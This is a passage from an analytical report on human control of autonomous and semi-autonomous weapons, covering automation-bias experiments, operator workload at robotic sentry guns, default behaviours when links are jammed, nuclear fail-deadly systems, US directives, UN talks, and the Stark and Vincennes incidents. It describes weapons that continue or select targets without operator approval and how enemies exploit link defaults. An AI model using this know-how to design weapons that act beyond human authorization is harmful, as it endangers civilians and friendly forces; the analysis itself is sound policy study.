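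Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are of all trials, including ones where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The result is encouraging for military training, but the experiment can't prove that training caused the difference, and the two surveys were three years apart.

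### People who distrust good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice when they should trust it. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets didn't follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and members of the public didn't in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias.

I would be wary of that comparison if it decided anything important, and so should the reader.

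The counts suggest that the measured aversion is inflated. The 236 cadets each identified five of the easier aircraft and received an algorithm's advice on four in nine of them, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The analysis has 516, so it appears to include nearly all of them, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and kept his answer would then count as averse. By the paper's own account, its measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of civilian tasks, uses a cleaner measure that counts only cases in which the person and the machine disagreed at first.

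Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the gap, and the team found no automation bias.

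This is one study, as Shereshevsky stresses, and people may be more careful when researchers are watching. It also compares trust in two sources without checking whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. That matters because an explanation that makes an officer more willing to approve a strike helps only if the strike is proper.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels did not significantly improve or worsen decisions in simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes.

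These results conflict less than they appear to. A 2025 review found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the advice. Soldiers on duty have more reason to check, so Holbrook's percentages may not apply to them.

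But a referral sends the operator the cases that are hard to judge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which confidence was low. Showing people the model's two leading answers made them much more accurate when the model was right and gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. High stakes may not protect operators from a model's mistakes either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer over their decisions but deferred more often to wrong advice, although this was a trend rather than a firm result. An experienced sentry will probably overrule a bad label when the picture is clear, but may not when it shows only a shape in the rain.

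### One operator and twelve guns

An army saves few soldiers if every robotic gun needs its own operator, so one person may watch several. Suppose he watches twelve guns and spends 20 seconds on each request to confirm a target's identity, including the time to notice it. He can handle 180 requests an hour from all twelve combined.

If referrals arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator starts on a case as s × ρ / (1 − ρ), where s is the average time per case and ρ is the share of the operator's time spent on cases.

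| Referrals per gun per hour | Total per hour | Share of his time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7% | 1.4 s |
| 6 | 72 | 40% | 13 s |
| 12 | 144 | 80% | 80 s |
| 30 | 360 | 200% | Grows without limit |

In the bottom row, perhaps on a windy night when branches keep setting off the sensors, three more cases arrive each minute than the operator can judge. After ten minutes, 30 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait ten minutes. The system also fails at much lower referral rates. At 12 referrals per gun, the operator can keep up with a fifth of his time to spare, but the average wait is still 80 seconds, and the man on the track needs only 29 seconds to reach the post.

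A long queue lets attackers walk in if the guns need the operator's consent to fire, whereas if the guns fire unless the operator vetoes it, they start to fire at people the operator has never seen. With 360 referrals an hour and time to judge only 180, at least half would expire unanswered, and on an ordinary night nearly all of those would be branches, animals and friends.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. An operator who has dismissed 199 harmless shapes is likely to dismiss the attacker who comes next. Unlike automation bias, which endangers the soldier, this error endangers the post.

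Faster software can increase the operator's workload. Shereshevsky compares a human team that might find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could produce 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. These figures are for planned strikes, which usually allow more time than a sentry post does, but someone still has to check each target.

Reports from Gaza illustrate the pressure on operators to confirm targets quickly. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 people as targets in the early weeks of the war. It cites reports that many operators approved the system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels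 that commanders accepted. Checking 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each, which is equivalent to 37 people working round the clock for a week.

### Getting a second opinion from the operator

Designers often suggest asking the operator for his own view before showing him the machine's. This keeps the machine's label from influencing his first judgement, but most of Holbrook's participants, who also answered first, still abandoned their answer when the robot gave a different one. So the system also has to keep the first answer and use it. If the operator answers "friend" and the robot labels the target "hostile", the gun could hold fire until somebody else has looked, rather than asking him to reconsider alone.

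Splitting the question into smaller ones may help more. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers didn't show the same pattern of being helped only when the model was right. At the post, the screen could show separate questions about whether the man is carrying anything, whether his hands are empty and whether he stopped when told to. The operator can answer these from the video without knowing what the robot has concluded.

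Requiring two people to confirm works well if they judge separately. If two operators like the one with the patrol list both had to approve each shot, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would approve shots at 0.4 of the 10 friends and 4.2 of the 4.7 attackers. The hostile share of approved targets would rise from 69 to 91 per cent, enough to meet the cautious threshold, but about 10 per cent of attackers would get through instead of 5. Most of the benefit disappears if both operators watch the same blurred video, or if one knows what the other decided. According to the NZ Herald, an Israeli intelligence analyst vets the machine's recommendations, and a senior officer then adds the ones the analyst approves to a list of targets. The officer already knows that the analyst approved them, so his check probably adds less than a separate one would.

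Seeded test cases, which have known answers and are mixed in with real cases, keep operators alert. Airports do the same when they insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans. Some test cases should include a wrong machine label. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore need occasional planted mistakes more as the software improves. The tests must never be able to fire a real gun. They also add delay, and one test for every 20 real cases would lengthen the average wait in the busy 144-referral example from 80 to 105 seconds.

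A minimum viewing time disables the "approve" button for a few seconds, which prevents the quickest rubber-stamping. There appears to be no published trial of it on a weapon, and *Raising the Stakes* gives some reason to doubt that it would work, since its participants took longer and still deferred. The delay also slows the queue. If the average case took 30 seconds instead of 20, the wait at six referrals per gun would rise from 13 to 45 seconds. The delay should apply only to approvals, so that an operator can stop a shot immediately.

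In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing participants how confident the software was helped them decide when to rely on it. Questions that prompted them to reflect made them think more critically, but risked making them overthink. If the confidence score is badly calibrated, showing it could persuade the operator to approve a shot that he would otherwise have refused.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend training operators and changing organisations as well as redesigning screens. If a commander rebukes an operator for every attacker let through but never asks about the shots the operator approves, the operator will learn to approve more shots, whatever the screen looks like.

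### Why missile crews use a veto

Requiring an operator's consent can be too slow against missiles. A missile at 900 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in about 17 seconds. If the ship has to fire at least 7 seconds before impact, the crew has 10 seconds to decide. An operator who takes 3 seconds per missile can approve three shots in that time, so if four missiles arrive together, the ship doesn't fire at the fourth. If the ship instead fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, it can engage all four, and the operator can spend the 10 seconds checking any missile that looks odd.

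The evidence is usually stronger too. For a fast object just above the sea, the probability that it is a missile may be 0.99, well above even the 0.83 threshold for an object that could be an airliner, so the weapon should fire if the operator does not answer. For the man on the track, the probability is 0.32 and the cautious threshold is 0.91, so without an answer the weapon should hold fire.

The US Navy has worked this way since 1980 with the Phalanx gun in its automatic mode. Horowitz writes that the gun has been safe for decades, including in recent use against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. That is a little generous, since a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target in 1996. He regards the decision to switch modes as human judgment, and it is, but the operator judges the situation as a whole, not each object the gun then fires at.

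Researchers have less evidence about how well people use a veto than about how well they give consent. When an operator has a veto, the deadly mistake is failing to object, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't test failures to act. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had crews at the controls.

The crew could also rely on a veto only for tracks that are very low, very fast and heading for the ship, and require consent for the rest. Firing at an object travelling at 250 metres a second at an altitude of 10,000 metres would then need somebody's approval, however many missiles were arriving at the same time.

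## What the weapon does when the operator cannot answer

Even an alert, well-trained operator cannot answer if the link to the weapon has failed. The weapon then follows whatever default its designers chose for a lost link or an expired deadline. An enemy may have caused the failure by jamming the link, which means drowning out its radio signal with noise. Jammers are cheap and very common at the front in Ukraine. Anyone who knows a weapon's default can try to trigger it, so designers have to consider what an enemy would gain by doing that.

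### Six defaults

| Default | Example | What an enemy gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Uran-9, a Russian armed ground robot (presumed) | A stationary vehicle to destroy or capture |
| Hold fire and keep watching | Sentry Tech, the Israeli border gun | A way past the gun |
| Return | MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone | The drone gives up its mission and flies a predictable route |
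| Self-destruct | Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, if it finds no target in its search area | One fewer weapon, and perhaps some say in where the pieces fall |
| Continue against an approved target | Ukrainian attack drones with terminal guidance | Little protection, though the operator can no longer call off the attack |
| Select a new target | Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars | Nothing, because no operator is involved, though a decoy may still fool it |

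Links often fail without any jamming. A Russian military research institute reported that during trials in Syria in 2018, the Uran-9 lost contact with its operators 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Published accounts don't describe what the robot did during these outages. Ground vehicles usually stop by default, which could leave one stationary and exposed in battle until contact returns.

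The attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people, is the clearest evidence of the harm that holding fire can cause. According to Israeli officials who spoke to the New York Times, Hamas drones dropped explosives on remotely controlled guns and communication towers along the Gaza border. Soldiers in distant control rooms lost much of their ability to see the fence or fire on anyone crossing it.

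A gun that fired by itself after losing contact might have stopped some of the attackers, except where a drone had wrecked the gun. It might also have shot soldiers and residents running for cover. The army had relied on the guns and cameras and kept few troops behind them, so when the guns stopped firing, hardly anyone was there to take over. A gun that holds fire when its link fails needs somebody nearby who will notice and can respond.

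Returning to base is a sensible default for an expensive drone, but it requires an accurate position. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone almost intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the control link, which put the drone on autopilot, and then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody has settled the matter publicly. Owners of small commercial drones can usually choose whether the drone hovers, lands or flies home when it loses the signal, but one that flies home can lead the enemy to its pilot.

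Sometimes the weapon's default behavior fails along with its link to the operator. In September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reaper drones over northern Afghanistan because the crew had lost control of it and it was about to leave Afghan airspace.

Self-destruction suits missiles, which can't land or wait. The crew launching a Brimstone missile can tell it where to search, and if it finds nothing there that matches its target description, it destroys itself. The same default would be a poor choice for a sentry gun, since anyone with a jammer could make the gun destroy itself.

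### Finishing an attack that an operator has approved

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and the pilot steers by watching the video. The signal is often worst in the last few hundred metres, where the drone drops behind trees or buildings and gets closer to any jammer on its target. Terminal guidance software steers the drone over this stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software compares each new picture with the previous one and steers to keep the vehicle in the centre. The drone keeps flying toward the vehicle even if the pilot then loses the video.

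The benefit of autonomous guidance seems to be large. Kateryna Bondar of the research institute CSIS estimated in March 2025 that it could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed per hit would fall from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. Her figures don't come from a controlled trial, but buyers evidently believe something like them, because in July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

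On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with drones that it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The SBU said afterwards that some of the drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence, and set off their warheads automatically on reaching their assigned aircraft. This is the attacker's own account. The targets also suited a default of continuing the attack, because parked bombers stay still and look like nothing else on the airfield.

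There is less evidence from 2026. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarises press coverage, cites Reuters on the use of semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. It also cites a November 2026 NPR report that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Both reports are consistent with the use of drones whose pilots pick the target and whose software finishes the attack. There is no public count of how many strikes were finished by software, or of how many hit something other than the chosen target.

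Jamming a drone that continues its attack without a link mostly stops the pilot from calling off the attack. He may want to do so if a child walks up to the target vehicle or its crew climbs out with their hands raised. The makers of the American Switchblade, a small attack drone, advertise that its operator can call off an attack in the final seconds, but he can do this only while the link works.

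An approval therefore gets less reliable with age. Suppose each second there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change that would have made the operator call off the attack. The probability of at least one such change in t seconds is 1 − 0.999ᵗ.

| Time between lost link and impact | Chance that the approval is out of date |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds (500 metres at 25 m/s) | 2% |
| 80 seconds (2 kilometres) | 8% |
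| 10 minutes | 45% |
| 30 minutes | 83% |

The rate is invented, and it would be far lower for a tank in an empty field than for a car in a town, but it shows that "continue against an approved target" covers very different weapons. A drone finishing a twenty-second dive behaves much like a bullet in flight, while one that circles for half an hour before attacking is acting on stale information. Designers can limit this by giving each approval an expiry time, after which the drone breaks off the attack.

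The software can also lose the vehicle behind smoke and then lock on to a similar one, so that the drone selects a new target without anyone intending it to. Some drones appear to be designed to select their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an examination of captured Russian V2U drones and said that they could search for and choose targets by themselves. The agency was describing an enemy's weapon, and it gave no figures on how well the drones chose.

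Another remedy is to make the link harder to cut. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. But the fibre can snag or break, so these drones also need a default action for when the link is lost.

### Bombers that turned back

Nuclear forces have the same problem, on a much larger scale, because the people authorized to give orders may be dead. From the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command could send its bombers towards the Soviet Union on a warning that might be false. The bombers flew to a point well outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a crew whose radio had failed would also turn back. The command called this "fail safe" and later "positive control".

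On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command lost contact with the air-defence headquarters in Colorado and with the early-warning radars at the same moment. Because a Soviet attack would have looked the same, bomber crews on the ground prepared for take-off. A bomber already flying near the radar at Thule, in Greenland, confirmed that the base was still there. The lines were supposed to be separate, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a piece of equipment had overheated.

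Fail-safe bombers turn back unless they receive an order to attack, so an enemy who blocks the order escapes retaliation. This gives him a reason to attack the communications that carry it. The United States therefore spent heavily on extra ways to send the order, including a command aircraft that it kept in the air around the clock and rockets that could broadcast a recorded message.

The alternative is for the weapon to retaliate when its operator cannot answer. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 from a surprise attack and lose 10 if the other side retaliated, and has a 95 per cent chance of killing or cutting off everyone who could order retaliation. If the surviving weapons wait for an order, his expected loss is 0.5, so the attack looks worthwhile. If they retaliate nine times in ten without an order, his expected loss is about 9, and he has little to gain by destroying the command. This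 is the case for fail-deadly design in nuclear deterrence.

### Perimeter and the letters of last resort

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter, which began duty in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems. By his account, loss of contact alone could not start a launch. The leadership first had to activate the system in a crisis. Its sensors then looked for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and it checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

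Jamming the General Staff's communications would therefore have achieved nothing by itself. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but Yarynich said they rejected it and kept people at the last step. Other accounts describe the system as more automatic than that. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed and was on duty.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an attack. Yarynich argued that it instead protected the leadership from its own haste. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar has a few minutes to decide, and he may launch early for fear of being killed before he can respond. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to see whether the warning is false. On that view, a fail-deadly system made the leadership less likely to launch by mistake. The argument is plausible, but Yarynich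 had worked on the system, and the argument depends on its sensors never registering an accident as an attack.

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, who keep them in a safe and open them only if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the checks for this include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister can reportedly tell the commanders to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment, or to join an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

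It isn't clear whether the British system is fail-deadly, because the prime minister's letters to submarine commanders may say not to fire. Deterrence depends on an attacker being unable to know what they say. British submarines, unlike American ones, need no code from shore to launch. If every communication link failed, American crews would hold fire and British crews would follow the prime minister's letter.

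### Why the argument fails for a sentry gun

Someone defending a post could use the argument made for fail-deadly nuclear systems. If a gun holds fire whenever its link is down, an attacker gains by jamming the link, as Hamas gained by destroying the towers. A gun that fired when it lost contact would remove that gain.

The threat of retaliation deters only people who know about it and can choose to avoid it. A government deciding whether to launch missiles can do both, and an enemy officer planning a raid might. The threat can't deter the lost soldier on the track, because he isn't deciding whether to attack and probably doesn't know the link is down. Perimeter was also hard to trigger by accident because it required evidence of nuclear explosions, whereas a sentry gun can lose its link in a thunderstorm.

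Unlike an operator's absence from the room, a lost link can be evidence of an attack. Suppose that every attacker uses a jammer and that the link is otherwise down 5 per cent of the time. Of the 10 friends and 4.7 attackers who fail three challenges in every 1,000 arrivals, the gun would face 0.5 friends and all 4.7 attackers with the link down. Someone who had failed every challenge would then be hostile with probability 0.90, just short of the cautious threshold of 0.91, and a designer might be tempted to let the gun fire.

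The result depends on links being reliable. On a front where both sides jam all day and the link is down half the time, the gun would face 5 friends and 4.7 attackers, and the probability falls to 0.48. The result also assumes that the enemy won't adapt. Once he learns that the gun shoots when it loses contact, he can switch on his jammer as a patrol is coming home and let the gun kill it. Jamming a fail-safe gun opens a way into the post, but he would still have to send someone up the track to use it, whereas he can turn a fail-deadly gun on its owners from a safe distance as often as he likes.

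The post can also remove the reward for jamming in other ways. It can have a lost link set off an alarm that wakes the guards, or connect the weapon to its operator by cable, which is harder to jam than radio. A country that has just lost its capital has no such fallback, which is why people have taken the fail-deadly argument seriously for nuclear weapons.

### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

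The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, set a rule on lost links that writers often quote, though it is no longer in force. The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. If communications degraded or failed, the weapon could still engage targets that an authorised operator had already selected, but it was not to select and engage any others.

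The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version, omits that sentence. It still restricts semi-autonomous weapons to targets that an operator has selected, but only through its definition of such weapons. A drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it no longer counts as purely semi-autonomous. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that a weapon with such a mode now needs senior review. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, treats this as a clarification.

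Under the new wording, reviewers appear to decide a question that a flat design rule used to settle. Officials could approve a drone that selects new targets when jammed, or exempt it if it only defends against equipment in a way the directive lists. Under the old text, officials could not have approved it as a semi-autonomous weapon, but they could have reviewed it as an autonomous one, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

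The 2023 directive's general rule on limits also applies when a link fails. A weapon that can't finish an engagement as intended has to stop, because it can't get further input from an operator while the link is down. But a drone that can still hit its approved target within those limits may carry on. The directive lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for a lost link. They must also make clear to operators which actions the weapon will perform by itself, and this ought to include what it does after losing contact.

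Under the 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. An operator who approves "the four tanks on that road" has selected targets, and a drone may go on attacking them after the link drops. But if he approves "any T-72 you find", the drone selects the targets, with or without a link. Scharre considers this definition the directive's most important clarification.

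The 2023 text also makes lost links more dangerous. Under the 2012 rules, a supervised weapon could skip the senior review only if it was defending people at the same place, who could walk over and switch it off. Scharre notes that the 2023 text drops this requirement. A weapon can now skip the review even if it is elsewhere on a network or on a vessel with no crew, as long as its targets are equipment and an operator supervises it. If that operator can only veto shots, a broken link leaves the weapon firing with nobody able to stop it. The directive requires operators to be able to stop such a weapon even when it malfunctions, but it doesn't specify how they would do this without a link.

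The review may be a weak safeguard. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019, seven years after the review began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Any one of the senior officials involved can now ask for a waiver, while the old text named them jointly. Human Rights Watch also objects that the revision removed several references to "control", including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official told campaigners that this was for technical accuracy. The objection has some force, but the new text still requires protection against unauthorised parties "interfering" with a weapon.

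### The 2026 review and the defence bill

In June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by late November, so any effect on lost links is unknown. It may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine forecasts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It also states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the doctrine's forecast is right, more weapons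 will depend on a person who can object, and losing the link to that person is worse for these weapons than for ones that wait for approval.

Spending plans are moving faster than the published rules. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day, the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028.

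Congress may write its own rule. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene in or end an attack, and have "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control". The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

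The bill uses "fail-safe" for a mechanism that hands control to a person, whereas here it means that the weapon withholds force. Handing over control is useful only if the person can reach the weapon, and he often can't when the link is down. A drone with excellent manual controls could still attack a new target after being jammed. To be fail-safe in the sense used here, it would also need a rule to withhold force when nobody takes over. The summary mentions no such rule, although the final wording or later regulations could supply one.

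The draft also bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would rule out an American version of Perimeter with no people at the last step. It would give the Pentagon's testing office more to check in the same year the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

None of this was law in October, when National Law Review described the final bill as still undecided, and no later report shows that it has passed. The committee's text has to get through the full Senate and negotiations with the House of Representatives. The incident reports might be its most useful part, since outsiders currently have no figures on how often an American weapon loses its link or what it does next.

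### Mines that switch themselves off

Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, limits how long some weapons that nobody can contact may remain active. At least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, usually when its battery runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to mines laid by hand unless troops fence, mark and watch the minefield.

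If an army scatters 1,000 mines that just meet the protocol's standard, up to 100 could still be live after a month and only one after four months. The backup must therefore disable about 99 per cent of the mines that fail to explode on time. A mine remains fail-deadly while it works, but the protocol limits how long that lasts. These limits have become more important since 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. All five remain bound by the protocol.

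A mine that becomes safe when its battery runs down needs no signal, so an enemy can't prevent this by jamming. A sentry gun or loitering drone could work the same way, with permission to fire that lapses after a fixed time unless an operator renews it. The drawback is that the weapon would stop firing during a long siege if nobody could renew the permission, as would launchers that need regular codes from the country that sold them. The mine treaty also limits how often the deactivation mechanism may fail, so somebody can test a batch and reject it. The Pentagon's directive requires only that the level of failure be "acceptable".

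### The Geneva talks

The mine rules belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At their review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed that a group of government experts should "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The agreement creates no new duties yet. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible.

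The main dispute was over the word "negotiate". Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, but some delegations rejected the word. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had also proposed binding negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

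Those opponents wanted different things. The United States had suggested five more years of work towards a non-binding text, which it argued would be easier to update and would not divide countries by whether they had ratified a treaty. Diplomats told the Guardian that American delegates were seeking a compromise while Russia was using procedure to stall, according to Banner and Backbone. The newspaper also listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. But NPR had counted France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, so those two countries' positions are unclear.

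The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. But the convention works by consensus, so that vote doesn't bind the few states that object. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. The ban would cover a drone that picks a new person to attack after losing its link. Thoeni told reporters that the next two years should clarify which weapons the law already prohibits and which states can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

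The draft texts that the experts debated in 2024 and 2025 would have states limit a weapon's targets, area and time of operation. They listed possible measures, including a way for operators to intervene or deactivate the weapon, and mechanisms by which it destroys or deactivates itself. Delegations disputed much of the wording, including how far such measures should be obligatory. An operator can't intervene if jamming cuts the link, but a weapon that deactivates itself on a timer becomes safe without one. The drafts gave no failure rates like those for mines, and they did not specify what a weapon should do between losing contact with its operator and reaching the end of its timer.

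## Mistaken identity in combat, from 1987 to 2026

Militaries sometimes investigate when a weapon hits friendly forces or lets an attacker through, and those investigations are the best public evidence of how failure defaults work in practice. In these incidents, people made most of the fatal decisions, usually because they trusted a label that a computer or another operator had put on a radar track.

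### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf. A radar aircraft reported an Iraqi warplane heading south, and the ship's radar detected the warplane at about 70 miles. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi but missed its turn towards them.

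The crew never established what the pilot intended. Iraqi aircraft often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and none had attacked an American warship, so the officers on watch assumed this one was harmless. They didn't radio the pilot to ask who he was until the last couple of minutes, when he had already fired an Exocet anti-ship missile or was about to. He didn't answer. A lookout saw the missile seconds before it hit. Another missile followed, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

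The Stark fired no weapons. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby, though it might not have helped even in automatic mode, because the ship's superstructure may have blocked its view. Everyone held fire by default, and the result was a false negative.

The Navy removed the captain. It also gave commanders in the Gulf revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they didn't have to wait for someone to shoot at them and that their first duty was to protect their ships and crews.

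### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the aircraft correctly. The system's recordings show it climbing steadily at an airliner's speed and transmitting a civil transponder code.

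The crew labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because of where it had come from. An operator then reported a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation concluded that the operator had probably left his equipment set to the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Others in the control room reported that the tracked aircraft was descending towards them and speeding up, which the recordings contradict. Fogarty attributed these reports to stress and to people unconsciously fitting the data to the attack they expected.

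Some later analysts have blamed a change of track number instead. The system had merged two track numbers for the airliner, and the discarded one may have gone to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. If the captain asked about the old number, he would have received accurate information about that aircraft instead of the airliner. Fogarty's report doesn't settle this.

The ship also challenged the aircraft by radio, but it sent most of the warnings on a military distress frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which ran its own investigation, thought the pilots were unlikely to have recognised that the warnings on the civil frequency were meant for them. Captain Will Rogers had only a few minutes after the aircraft took off to decide whether to fire. He took the silence and the reports of a dive as signs of an attack and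 ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

The computer measured the aircraft's height correctly, but people misreported it, and a person gave the order to fire. Aegis's automatic firing mode played no part. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show height, so he relied on others to read it from smaller ones. Fogarty recommended changing the displays, and the Navy began a research programme on decision-making under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

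### How far the Stark shaped the Vincennes

The revised rules are the clearest link between the attack on the Stark and Rogers's decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, cited them when he reviewed Fogarty's report and defended Rogers. After the Stark, captains knew that an attacker could hit their ship while they waited for proof. In terms of the firing threshold, the attack raised the apparent harm of letting an attacker through.

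The attack on the Stark should not have made weak evidence enough for the Vincennes to fire, at least if its captain was counting lives. If holding fire against an attacker would lead to 37 deaths, as on the Stark, and mistakenly shooting down the airliner would kill 290 people, firing would save lives on average only if the probability that the aircraft was attacking exceeded 290 / 327, or 0.89. If the captain expected an attack to kill 400 of his crew, the threshold would fall to 0.42. Nobody on the Vincennes made this calculation, and they thought the likely target was a fighter with two people in it.

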